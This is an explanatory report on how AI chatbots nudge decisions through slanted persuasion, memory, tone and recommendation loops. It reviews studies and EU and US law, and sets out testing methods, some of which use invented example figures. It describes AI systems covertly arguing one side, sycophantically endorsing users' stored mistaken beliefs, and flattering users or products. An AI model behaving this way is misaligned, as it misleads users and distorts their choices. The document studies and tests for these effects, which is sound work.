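A chatbot that leans towards one view also needs an opportunity to influence people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. A comparison group used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation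 about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the topic mentioned. Even among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. The chatbot also wrote a median of just 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

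The experiment doesn't show what personalisation adds, because it tested a slanted assistant and all versions could draw on notes that participants had brought from the AI they used before. It is also better evidence about politics than about personal advice, because a chatbot has to wait for an opening to mention basic income, while the nurse provides an opening when she asks whether to take a job.

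### The mixed evidence from politics

Most research on personalised persuasion by AI concerns political opinions. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which GPT-4 debated political topics with people. When it had background information about its opponent, such as demographic details, it changed more minds than human debaters did. That comparison alone doesn't show that personalisation made the difference, because a model may persuade better than a person for other reasons.

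Comparisons of the same model with and without personal details have mostly found smaller effects from personalisation. Hackenburg and others (2025) ran experiments with about 77,000 people for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. *Tailored to you* reports that adapting the arguments in these experiments to people's demographics or initial views had only a small effect compared with changing the model, its training or its instructions. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), persuasion in the experiments came mainly from how rich the answers were in facts.

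Experiments by Lin and others show how a missing baseline can mislead. According to Yazan and colleagues, chatbots in the first three experiments all personalised their answers to people's political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group without personalised answers and found no significant difference.

*Tailored to you* describes a 2024 study by Matz and others in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's personality or political outlook. These messages were more persuasive than generic ones and affected how much people were willing to pay or donate. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that other large studies found little benefit from personalisation over a strong generic prompt. Someone testing a product can reasonably expect a small average effect, with larger effects possible where the personal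 details bear directly on the decision.

### When memory makes a model more agreeable

An ordinary chatbot can favour one side without being instructed to, because its memory may contain the user's earlier opinion. If the nurse said last week that she was excited about the new job, a saved note of this could tilt today's answer towards accepting it, even if she asks a neutral question. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) treats this as a distinct form of sycophancy because the opinion comes from memory rather than the current message.

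*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect with real conversations from 38 US students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts in which an online forum had blamed the writer. The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile extracted from that history. The researchers counted the answers that didn't suggest the writer had done anything wrong.

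| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

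The paper gives these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, because they come from a statistical model of the share of sycophantic answers. They also vary too much between AI models for a single figure to describe the effect of memory.

Some of the increase does not depend on information about the user. Llama became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 9 points, when given unrelated conversations that contained no information about the student. The memory profiles had a larger effect than the chat histories, but only the profiles came with an instruction to personalise, so either the profile or the instruction could explain the difference.

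Jain and colleagues found a subtler effect in explanations of political topics, which they tested in two of the models. When the model could accurately infer a student's views, answers written with the student's chat history reflected those views more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. On average, though, answers written with the chat history didn't reflect students' views more closely.

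Bensal and colleagues separated the effect of the stored notes from the effect of the instruction. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, then asked a model a related question in a new session. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without context but wrongly, in line with the user's belief, with it.

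With GPT-5.2, the rate on moral questions was 5.7% when the model saw the full chat and 41.2% when it saw notes from a memory system called Mem0. With notes from two other memory systems, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% to about 3% or 4%. Notes therefore had a much larger effect on moral questions, even though the researchers chose questions on which most people agreed.

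The researchers then combined different contents with different prompts. These are the rates for the moral questions:

| | Minimal prompt | Prompt used for memories |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Both the notes and the memory prompt increased sycophancy. Replacing the chat with notes added 15 percentage points under the minimal prompt and 10 under the memory prompt. The memory prompt added 9 points with the full chat and about 4 with the notes.

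Bensal and colleagues attribute the effect of the notes to what extraction leaves out. A note may record a user's belief but omit the assistant's reply that it is wrong. With Mem0, the rate was about the same whether the assistant had supported the mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction, because the notes then recorded the user's new view. Replacing the notes with a summary of about the same length that included both sides of the conversation also reduced the rate, from 41.0% to 12.8%.

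Memory moves the model's answers towards what the user said earlier, whether or not it was true, so it can also correct mistakes. When the user in the stored conversation was right, memory systems led the model to correct between 72% and 87% of its wrong answers on moral questions.

These rates apply to conversations that the researchers designed around a mistake, so they don't show how often memory makes an ordinary answer worse. *PersistBench* (2026) reports even higher rates. On average, models endorsed users' stored beliefs in over 90% of its tests, and disabling memory substantially reduced these failures. Rates this close to the maximum confirm that the problem exists but do little to show how common it is.

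### Five days of personalised advice

None of those memory tests involved people making decisions. *Tailored to you* comes closer. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a profile from a long questionnaire for another, and had neither for a third.

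Most outcomes didn't differ detectably between the groups. As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, with or without personalisation. In a separate task, people in the personalised groups didn't accept more impossible suggestions for using a household object than those without personalisation, so there was no clear sign of greater overreliance.

After the first session, both personalised groups reported being less likely to follow the advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The paper suggests that people may have found it intrusive for a chatbot to know so much about them. That can't explain the result in the memory group, because its chatbot had no memories to use on the first day. The chatbot did have instructions on how to personalise, and these are a likelier cause, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

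Over the five days, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, although people in the memory group didn't report this. The difference was small, but it suggests a possible loop in which a chatbot that remembers prompts users to reveal more, which gives it more to personalise with.

### How clicks become rankings

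Recommendation feeds have a better-known loop of this kind. A feed selects posts, videos or products for each user, and it usually has to infer what she likes from her behaviour. It works in five steps:

1. The system predicts how likely the user is to click on each available item, based largely on past clicks.
2. It sorts the items by this prediction, sometimes together with other goals such as profit.
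3. The user sees the items near the top and misses many of the others.
4. She clicks on some of the items she has seen.
5. The system records the clicks and uses them for its next predictions.

The problem is that a click depends on position as well as interest:

expected clicks = times shown × chance that the user notices the item × chance that she opens it once she has noticed it

Suppose a user likes cycling and gardening equally, and opens 30% of the posts she notices on either topic. The feed shows her 100 posts on each but always puts cycling above gardening. She notices every cycling post and half of the gardening posts. She therefore opens 100 × 1 × 0.3 = 30 cycling posts and 100 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 gardening posts. If the system ignores position, it will estimate that she likes cycling twice as much as gardening.

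Now suppose the system divides the next 200 posts according to these clicks and keeps cycling on top:

| Round | Cycling posts shown | Gardening posts shown | Cycling clicks | Gardening clicks | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 15 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 133 | 67 | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 160 | 40 | 48 | 6 | 8 to 1 |

Her taste hasn't changed, but the apparent preference doubles in each round. The example leaves out the ways real systems usually limit this, such as showing some items at random. It shows how a feed can steer someone away from a topic even though its designers only wanted to give them what they like.

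Dividing the clicks by the number of posts she noticed corrects the mistake, since 30 ÷ 100 and 15 ÷ 50 both give 30%. This requires an estimate of how often she notices each position, which the system can get by swapping the order at random. If each topic is on top half the time, each gets an average of 22.5 clicks per 100 posts, and the apparent preference disappears.

The loop might also change the user's own preferences. After months of cycling posts, she may know more about cycling and have lost interest in gardening. *Tailored to you* cites earlier work warning that recommendation systems can shape people's preferences as well as follow them. A tester can check this by giving people with different feeds the same list, in random order, at the end of the experiment. If they still choose differently, the feeds have affected the users themselves and not only the system's estimates of what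 they like.

Velez and colleagues found some evidence in everyday use that a home page can influence what people talk about. Five weeks into their experiment, a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had come across basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic and financial topics on the home page. Over the next three weeks, the share rose to 60%. At the earlier pace, that rise would have taken about 11 more weeks.

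Everyone got these features at around the same time, so the comparison is between earlier and later weeks, not random groups, and outside events could have contributed to any change. A stronger field experiment would randomly assign the suggestions, or give some users a feed ranked by their clicks and others a feed in a fixed order. It would also record decisions, such as what people bought or joined, because people may click on a topic more only because the feed showed it more often.

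Jesse and Jannach point out that a system can deliberately combine what a user will probably like with what she might benefit from exploring. For example, a recipe site could list the unhealthy dishes she usually chooses and highlight a healthier one. Testers should measure the highlight's effect separately from the ranking's, or they may attribute it to her taste.

### How to test with and without the profile

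The basic test is to send the same request with and without the profile, then compare both the answers and what people decide. Several versions are needed, because a personalised prompt usually contains an instruction and extra text as well as facts about the user. These invented results show how often a chatbot advises the nurse to accept the job in 400 runs of each version:

| Version | Advises her to accept |
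|---|---|
| No profile and no instruction to personalise | 50% |
| Instruction to personalise, but an empty profile | 60% |
| Instruction and an irrelevant profile | 61% |
| Instruction and her real profile | 80% |

The real profile and instruction together add 30 percentage points. The instruction alone adds 10, and replacing the irrelevant profile with the real one adds 19. The one-point difference between an empty and an irrelevant profile is well within the margin of error of about 7 points for a comparison between two versions.

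A full test has these steps:

1. Choose requests about real decisions, and write down in advance which facts about the user should affect the advice. For the nurse, a mortgage should matter and her favourite football team should not.
2. Run every version many times in new conversations. For each answer, record the recommendation, the facts it mentions, their order and how certain it sounds.
3. Remove one note at a time from the real profile. If the advice changes when the mortgage disappears, the system may be using a good reason. If it changes when "is excited about the new job" disappears, the system is repeating her own leaning back to her.
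4. Add notes that should not control the answer. One can be out of date, since *Memadapter* (2026) checks whether a system follows a user's newer preference instead of an older one. Another test, from *OP-Bench* (2026), is to ask about a plausible memory that doesn't exist and see whether the system confirms it.
5. Include questions with known answers and a stored mistake about each one. Count how many correct answers become wrong, and repeat the test with stored beliefs that are right.
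6. Run the usual randomised before-and-after test on people, giving them advice with or without their own profile. To isolate the framing, assign the recommendation at random too.
7. Repeat the test after several weeks of use, when the system has stored more notes.

In a live product, a company can also withhold a randomly chosen memory from some answers. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) proposes randomising which memories a system uses so that the system can learn whether they help. The resulting data could show whether a memory changes what people decide, if the company measures their decisions as well as their satisfaction.

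## Judging whether a nudge is acceptable

An experiment can show that a warm greeting leads more nurses to accept a job, but not whether that effect is bad. Without the greeting, the nurses might have underrated a good offer. Busch and Fletcher (2024), in *Harmful Online Choice Architecture*, point out that the defaults and rankings that mislead people also help them decide.

To judge a nudge, it helps to ask these questions in order:

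1. Does the user end up better off by her own lights?
2. Could she notice the influence and resist it?
3. Who gains from it?
4. Whom does it affect most?
5. How often does it happen?

### Better off by the user's own lights

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges that leave people better off "as judged by themselves". A tester who follows this standard judges a nudge by the nurse's priorities, not the tester's own. If she said beforehand that she wanted more time with her children, a nudge towards the job with the longer commute probably failed the standard, however good the pay.

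The standard is harder to apply when the decision changes the person's opinion of it. A nurse who accepts the job may make friends on the new ward and say a year later that she chose well, but she might have said the same if she had stayed. Later satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a nudge was acceptable. Researchers can get better evidence by recording people's goals before they see any advice, or by showing them both versions of the answer afterwards and asking which one they would rather have used to decide. Returned goods and cancelled subscriptions are also useful evidence, but they leave out people who regret a choice and are put off by the paperwork.

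### Noticing and resisting

Some critics object to nudges even when the outcome is good. *How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?* (Pedrazzoli, D'Asaro and Badino, 2023) cites the philosopher Luc Bovens, who worried about nudges that work "in the dark". Bovens distinguished between announcing a general policy of nudging and making each nudge visible to anyone who looks for it. A company can tell users that its chatbot has a friendly personality, but this won't help a nurse see how that friendliness affected the answer she gets. If the nudge is unintended, the company may not know about it either.

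People can also notice an influence and still be swayed by it. Investors noticed an AI's tailored arguments and changed their rankings anyway, and warnings about a slanted writing assistant didn't stop opinions from shifting. A tester can check whether disclosure helps by telling a random half of users about the nudge. If it affects them as much as it affects the other half, disclosure isn't enough to protect them.

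How easily a user can resist a nudge also depends on how much work it takes. Rejecting a preselected train takes one short reply, but a user whose summary leaves out the main complaint would have to read the reviews to find it, which the summary was meant to spare her.

### Who gains

A nudge can earn money and still be acceptable. An exercise app may keep more subscribers when its users get fitter, which benefits both sides. But profit can also explain why a harmful feature stays in a product even though nobody planned it. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem from the incentives" of businesses that depend on engagement. The brief advocates stricter law, but its claim is plausible because these businesses have reason to optimise for engagement.

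The most useful cases to examine are those where the company's interests differ from the user's. If a shop's chatbot sounds sure about expensive products and hesitant about equally good cheap ones, its tone needs a closer look. Profit is a less likely explanation for any effect on what users buy if the chatbot sounds equally sure about both.

### Whom it affects, and how often

A nudge can benefit people on average and still leave some of them worse off. Busch and Fletcher give the example of phones with pre-installed apps. Many buyers value the convenience, but some end up with apps they wouldn't have chosen. Adding up everyone's gains and losses is possible in theory, but Busch and Fletcher call it "near-impossible" in practice, partly because nobody knows how much weight to give each person. Policymakers usually focus on the group that loses, unless the benefits to others are very clear,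 and are especially reluctant to accept losses to vulnerable people in exchange for gains to others.

Vulnerability can also be temporary. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Comparing age groups would not detect temporary vulnerability, so testers should also compare messages written in different states of mind.

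Whether a nudge is acceptable depends partly on how often it is repeated, both to one person and across many people. If a nudge changes 2% of decisions, someone who asks a chatbot for advice once a week will make about one different decision a year, and someone who asks every day will make about seven. A single model also tends to nudge everyone in the same direction, so its effects don't cancel out as they partly would among a thousand shop assistants, some of whom oversell a vacuum cleaner while others criticise it.

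### When influence becomes manipulation

Calling a nudge manipulative implies that someone, or something, wronged the user. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what justifies this accusation, and the disagreement matters most when nobody intended the effect.

Thaler and Sunstein argue that no presentation is neutral, so whoever arranges the options should choose an arrangement that helps the people choosing. They add a publicity principle, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, which rules out policies that their makers couldn't or wouldn't defend in public. On this view, a company doesn't deserve blame for an effect it didn't foresee, but if it knows about the effect and keeps it, it must be willing to defend it publicly. The weakness of this view is that the company usually decides what counts as helping.

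*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. This wrongs her even if she ends up better off, because it undermines her autonomy. She acts on what she takes to be her own reasons when someone else has tampered with them. By this definition, an effect that nobody intended isn't manipulation. But a company that learns lonely users spend more after a warm reply, and quietly keeps the warmth for that reason, is manipulating them.

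In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Michael Klenk (2022) rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden, since a guilt trip can be obvious to its target and still be manipulative. For Klenk, a manipulator wants a particular reaction and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person good reasons for it. Manipulation therefore requires an aim to influence, but no plan to deceive or harm. A designer who lists advantages first only because it looks tidy isn't manipulating readers, but a team that trains a chatbot to win approval, and never asks whether users approve for good reasons, may well be. The difficulty is that careless influence is common in ordinary life. A friend whose enthusiasm for a holiday is infectious may not be thinking about reasons either, and few people would call her manipulative.

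In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and others (2023) assess the system rather than the company. They identify four relevant factors: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They define a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", the definition doesn't depend on whether software has intentions. Harm isn't part of the definition, so a system that covertly pushed people to exercise could also count as manipulative.

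A tester can look for such behaviour by removing the system's chance to influence the decision, for example by telling the chatbot that the nurse has already signed the contract. If the chatbot then stops flattering her about the job, that suggests the flattery served to influence her decision, but if it continues, habit is the simpler explanation.

The positions would probably give these verdicts on effects that nobody designed:

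| | Tidy template with an unforeseen effect | Flattery learned from user ratings | Warm voice kept after tests revealed its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein | Acceptable if users do better | Acceptable if users do better | The company must also be willing to defend it publicly |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Not manipulation | Not manipulation unless someone exploits it | Manipulation if the company covertly exploits the effect |
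| Klenk | Not manipulation | Manipulation if developers sought approval and ignored users' reasons | Manipulation if the company wants the effect and ignores users' reasons |
| Carroll and others | Not manipulation | Manipulation if the system acts as if it aims to change users covertly | Depends on how the system behaves |

An effect that isn't manipulation can still be bad for people. If the tidy template leads nurses into jobs they regret, the company should change it whether or not it counts as manipulation. The theories are more useful for deciding who is to blame. Klenk's suits an investigation of how a company developed its product, because under it, lack of intent is no defence if the company didn't care enough to check the product's effects.

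### The case for warmth, and the reply

A kind tone can be defended because good advice doesn't help people who ignore it, and a patient who ignores a cold doctor's correct advice may have listened to a kinder doctor. In two experiments, polite objections and encouraging directions got better results than blunt ones, although their content differed as well as their tone. Using personally relevant facts is easier to defend, because a fact such as the nurse's mortgage can give her a reason for a decision as well as nudge her towards it.

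However, the same cues also work when the advice is bad. Pedrazzoli and colleagues describe a shop assistant who can sell a jacket by explaining why it suits the customer or by flattering her. The explanation works less well if the jacket doesn't fit, but flattery works for any jacket. In the experiment on warm answers to factual questions, warmth had about the same estimated effect on agreement whether the answer was right or wrong.

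Whether warmth does more good than harm then depends on how often the system is right and on what is at stake:

net benefit = (extra right answers accepted × benefit of each) − (extra wrong answers accepted × cost of each)

If a cue raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, the net benefit is positive only when:

share of answers that are right > cost ÷ (cost + benefit)

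If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the system has to be right more than half the time for users to benefit on average from accepting its answers. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, the system has to be right more than 90% of the time. The same tone can therefore be harmless in a chatbot that recommends films and dangerous in one that answers questions about medicines.

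Personal relevance is only a partial exception, because it makes an argument easier to take in without making the conclusion right. A system can cite the nurse's mortgage to support a poor recommendation while leaving out a better permanent job elsewhere.

### What the law requires

The main rules in the European Union and the United States look largely at effects, so a lack of intent is rarely a complete defence. They differ more in what they cover and how much harm they require. This was the position in early December 2026:

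| Rule | Status | Is intent required? | Effect required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Not to cause harm, but "purposefully" leaves some doubt about the technique | Distorted behaviour and significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | No | Deception, manipulation or impaired choice |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | No, for misleading practices | A likely effect on a consumer's decision |
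| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposal only | Not in its wording | Likely deception, manipulation or distorted economic behaviour |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | In force | No | Material deception, or substantial injury |

### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

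1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The wording, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, is ambiguous about intent. "Or the effect" suggests that nobody needs to have planned the distortion, but "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have planned the technique. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, makes clear that the company need not have intended significant harm.

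The European Commission's guidelines help a little with the word "purposefully". They describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or that objectively aim to do so. The second part of that description could cover a technique that a model picked up in training, even if nobody designed it to manipulate. The Commission adopted the guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibition began to apply. But they are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, and the courts will decide what "purposefully" covers.

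The guidelines also address whether a user could resist. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on subliminal techniques covers people who know about the technique but can't resist its effect. A company could therefore still breach the ban even if it tells users that its chatbot may influence them.

A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that this ban has the same "objective or effect" test and the same threshold of significant harm. It omits the word "purposefully", so it covers unintended effects more easily. However, the listed vulnerabilities do not include loneliness or a bad week at work.

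The harm threshold keeps most unintended nudges outside both bans. Recital 29 refers to important effects on people's physical or psychological health or finances, so losing a pension might qualify, but buying a disappointing headset wouldn't. For exploited vulnerabilities, the recital also covers harm that builds up over time, which could matter for a system that someone uses every day.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the AI Act in July 2026. The practices it added to Article 5 concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so they don't cover the tone or framing of advice.

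### The Digital Services Act and consumer law

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely. It doesn't require significant harm. It doesn't require intent either, since Recital 67 describes such practices as distorting people's choices "either on purpose or in effect".

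Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, which store information from their users and spread it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. A chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't obviously fit that definition. Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers.

The directive therefore matters more for many commercial nudges. A practice is misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and change her decision, even if the information is correct. This could apply to a slanted summary in which every sentence is true. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company had given one customer a wrong date, so he paid for a few days of service he didn't need. The EU's Court of Justice held that it made no difference that the error was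 unintentional or affected only one person.

Businesses that can't avoid influencing people still struggle to tell which influences are lawful. Jakubek (2026), in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, calls this uncertainty a "lose-lose scenario" because consumers also remain exposed.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Act is "a proposal, not law" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), and Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months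 after the Act came into force.

Article 10(1) would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The test is the interface's likely effect, not the trader's motive. The rule would also apply to every trader with an online interface, so a company that sells a chatbot would no longer be exempt for not being a platform. The courts would probably have to decide whether a reply's tone is part of the "interface".

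Two other changes could matter for conversational nudges. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a "transactional decision", so keeping someone talking could be unfair even if they buy nothing. They also welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. Those circumstances would, however, have to be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

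Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that it mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting businesses. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted consumers to be able to opt in. An off switch also depends on users noticing the influence.

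Busch and Fletcher recommended in 2024 that the rules not be limited to intentional harm or to deception. They also proposed giving regulators access to companies' behavioural tests. This would particularly help with nudges that are not recorded in any design document. Their project had support or input from several regulators and companies, including Amazon and TikTok.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

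Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions.

The US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This is close to asking whether a nudge leaves users worse off and whether they could have resisted it. Under the agency's policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a nudge that harms each user only slightly can still count if it reaches many users.

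Neither test requires intent. Warmth alone would be hard to challenge as deceptive, since a greeting makes no claim about a product. A confident tone would be easier to challenge if it led reasonable people to believe an unreliable answer is reliable. Many states have similar laws.

### A warm tone and wrong answers

A chatbot answers questions about medicines, and 90% of its answers are right. After its developers give it a warmer voice, users accept 76% of its right answers, up from 70%, and 40% of its wrong ones, up from 30%.

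In every 1,000 answers, people accept 54 more right ones (900 × 0.06) and 10 more wrong ones (100 × 0.10). The voice therefore does more harm than good if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is more than 5.4 times the benefit of accepting a right one. This could easily be the case with medicines, because someone who doubts a right answer will often ask a pharmacist and lose ten minutes, while someone who accepts a wrong dose may end up in hospital.

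Users can see that the chatbot is friendly, but few would realise that its tone can affect what they believe about a dose. The company gains if users enjoy the service more. Frightened users may be the most affected. At a million answers a month, the warm voice would lead people to accept 10,000 more wrong answers. It is not acceptable here, though it might be in a chatbot that suggests recipes.

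The threat to health could meet the AI Act's harm threshold, but a regulator would also have to show that the warm tone was a manipulative or deceptive technique and that it appreciably impaired people's judgement. A regulator would find it easier to challenge the wrong answers than the tone.

### A coach whose praise works

A running app praises each completed session, and average exercise rises from 90 to 110 minutes a week. The praise came with the app's language model, and nobody chose it to increase exercise.

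Users installed the app because they wanted to exercise more, so the effect of its praise serves a goal they already had. They can see the praise and switch it off. The company gains when they keep using the app, but only if they benefit too. If most users still wanted the praise after learning what it did, there would be little reason to object to it.

However, the average includes 300 users, out of 10,000, who were already running more than their doctor or physiotherapist advised, and the praise makes them run more too. The praise is acceptable for the other 9,700 but not for these 300, and the others' gains don't make up for their injuries. Daily repetition increases the risk, since someone who has heard "seven days in a row!" may run on the eighth with a sore knee. An app that kept praising a user whose data showed an eating disorder would come much closer to breaching the AI Act's ban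 on exploiting vulnerabilities.

### A summary that flatters a product

An online shop puts an AI summary above the customer reviews of a vacuum cleaner. The summary is accurate but leaves out the most common complaint, a weak battery. For every 1,000 visitors, purchases of the vacuum rise from 500 to 600, and returns rise from 40 to 84.

If the original 500 buyers behave as before, the 100 extra buyers account for all 44 extra returns. They return 44% of their purchases, compared with 8% for the rest. This is good evidence that many of them are worse off by their own judgment. The return rate probably understates their regret, because returning a vacuum cleaner takes effort.

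A shopper can't notice what the summary leaves out without reading the reviews. The shop gains, while buyers and the makers of better vacuum cleaners lose. People who trust the summary and skip the reviews bear most of the harm, and every visitor sees the same text. This nudge fails on all five questions, although each loss is small and nobody planned it.

The harm is far below the AI Act's threshold, but the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and US deception law could both apply, because a true but one-sided presentation can mislead people about something that matters to them. Under Klenk's theory, a manager who has seen the return figures and keeps the summary because sales are up, without caring why people are buying, has begun to manipulate them.

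## Finding the cause and reducing the effect

When a test shows that a chatbot tilts its advice, the team behind it has to find the cause. The tilt may come from the model's training, the developer's standing instructions, stored notes about the user, the interface, or the user's own wording. The right remedy depends on the source. For example, rewriting the instructions won't help much if the tilt comes from a stored note.

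### Changing one layer at a time

To trace a nudge, replace one layer with a plainer version, leave the others alone and repeat the test. Suppose a chatbot advises the nurse to accept the new job in 70% of runs when she leans towards it and in 30% when she leans away. The gap is 40 percentage points. These invented results show how the gap changes:

| Layer | What the tester changes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
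| None | Nothing | 40 points |
| Model training | Uses the previous version of the model | 18 points |
| Standing instructions | Replaces them with one neutral sentence | 30 points |
| Stored user data | Turns memory off | 28 points |
| User's wording | Removes her leaning from the question but not from memory | 12 points |

Using the previous model or asking the neutral question changes the gap most. With 400 runs for each leaning, a change in the gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the smaller gap with neutral instructions could be due to chance.

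The four reductions add up to 72 points, although the whole gap is only 40, because the layers depend on each other. An agreeable model needs a leaning to agree with, so removing either the agreeableness or the leaning removes much of the effect. It therefore makes little sense to say that training causes a certain percentage of a nudge. The tester should also work in the other direction, starting with the plainest version of everything and adding one suspect layer. If adding only the new model produces a large gap, the model can cause the problem without the instructions or memory.

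The interface needs a separate test because it can change what people do even when the answer's text stays the same. A tester has to show people the same text in different places or with different buttons, as in the experiment that placed shopping summaries before or after the reviews.

People outside the company can test some layers. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users reworded questions and compared ChatGPT with other chatbots or its own earlier versions. Rewording a question changes only one layer, but switching to another chatbot changes the model, its instructions and the interface at once.

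The wording of the question is a good place to start because sycophancy usually needs a cue. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a language model mostly agrees after the user has revealed an opinion or feeling, whereas a human flatterer may steer the conversation towards a chance to give a compliment. If the system still favours an option when neither the question nor its memory reveals the user's preference, it probably favours that option for everyone.

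Developers can also compare versions of the model from before and after each stage of training, and inspect its internal activity. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use such inspection to find which features of a situation led to unwanted behaviour. Either method can suggest a cause, but the best way to confirm it is still to change that cause and repeat the test.

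### How training on ratings rewards agreement

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same message.
2. A person picks the better answer.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
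4. They train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Agreement enters in step 2 if raters tend to pick answers that side with the user, even though no step includes an instruction to agree. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite Sharma and others, who found this tendency even after accounting for truthfulness. Raters may prefer a supportive answer because it feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake and think the wrong answer is right.

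The reward model turns this tendency into a number. In the usual version:

chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

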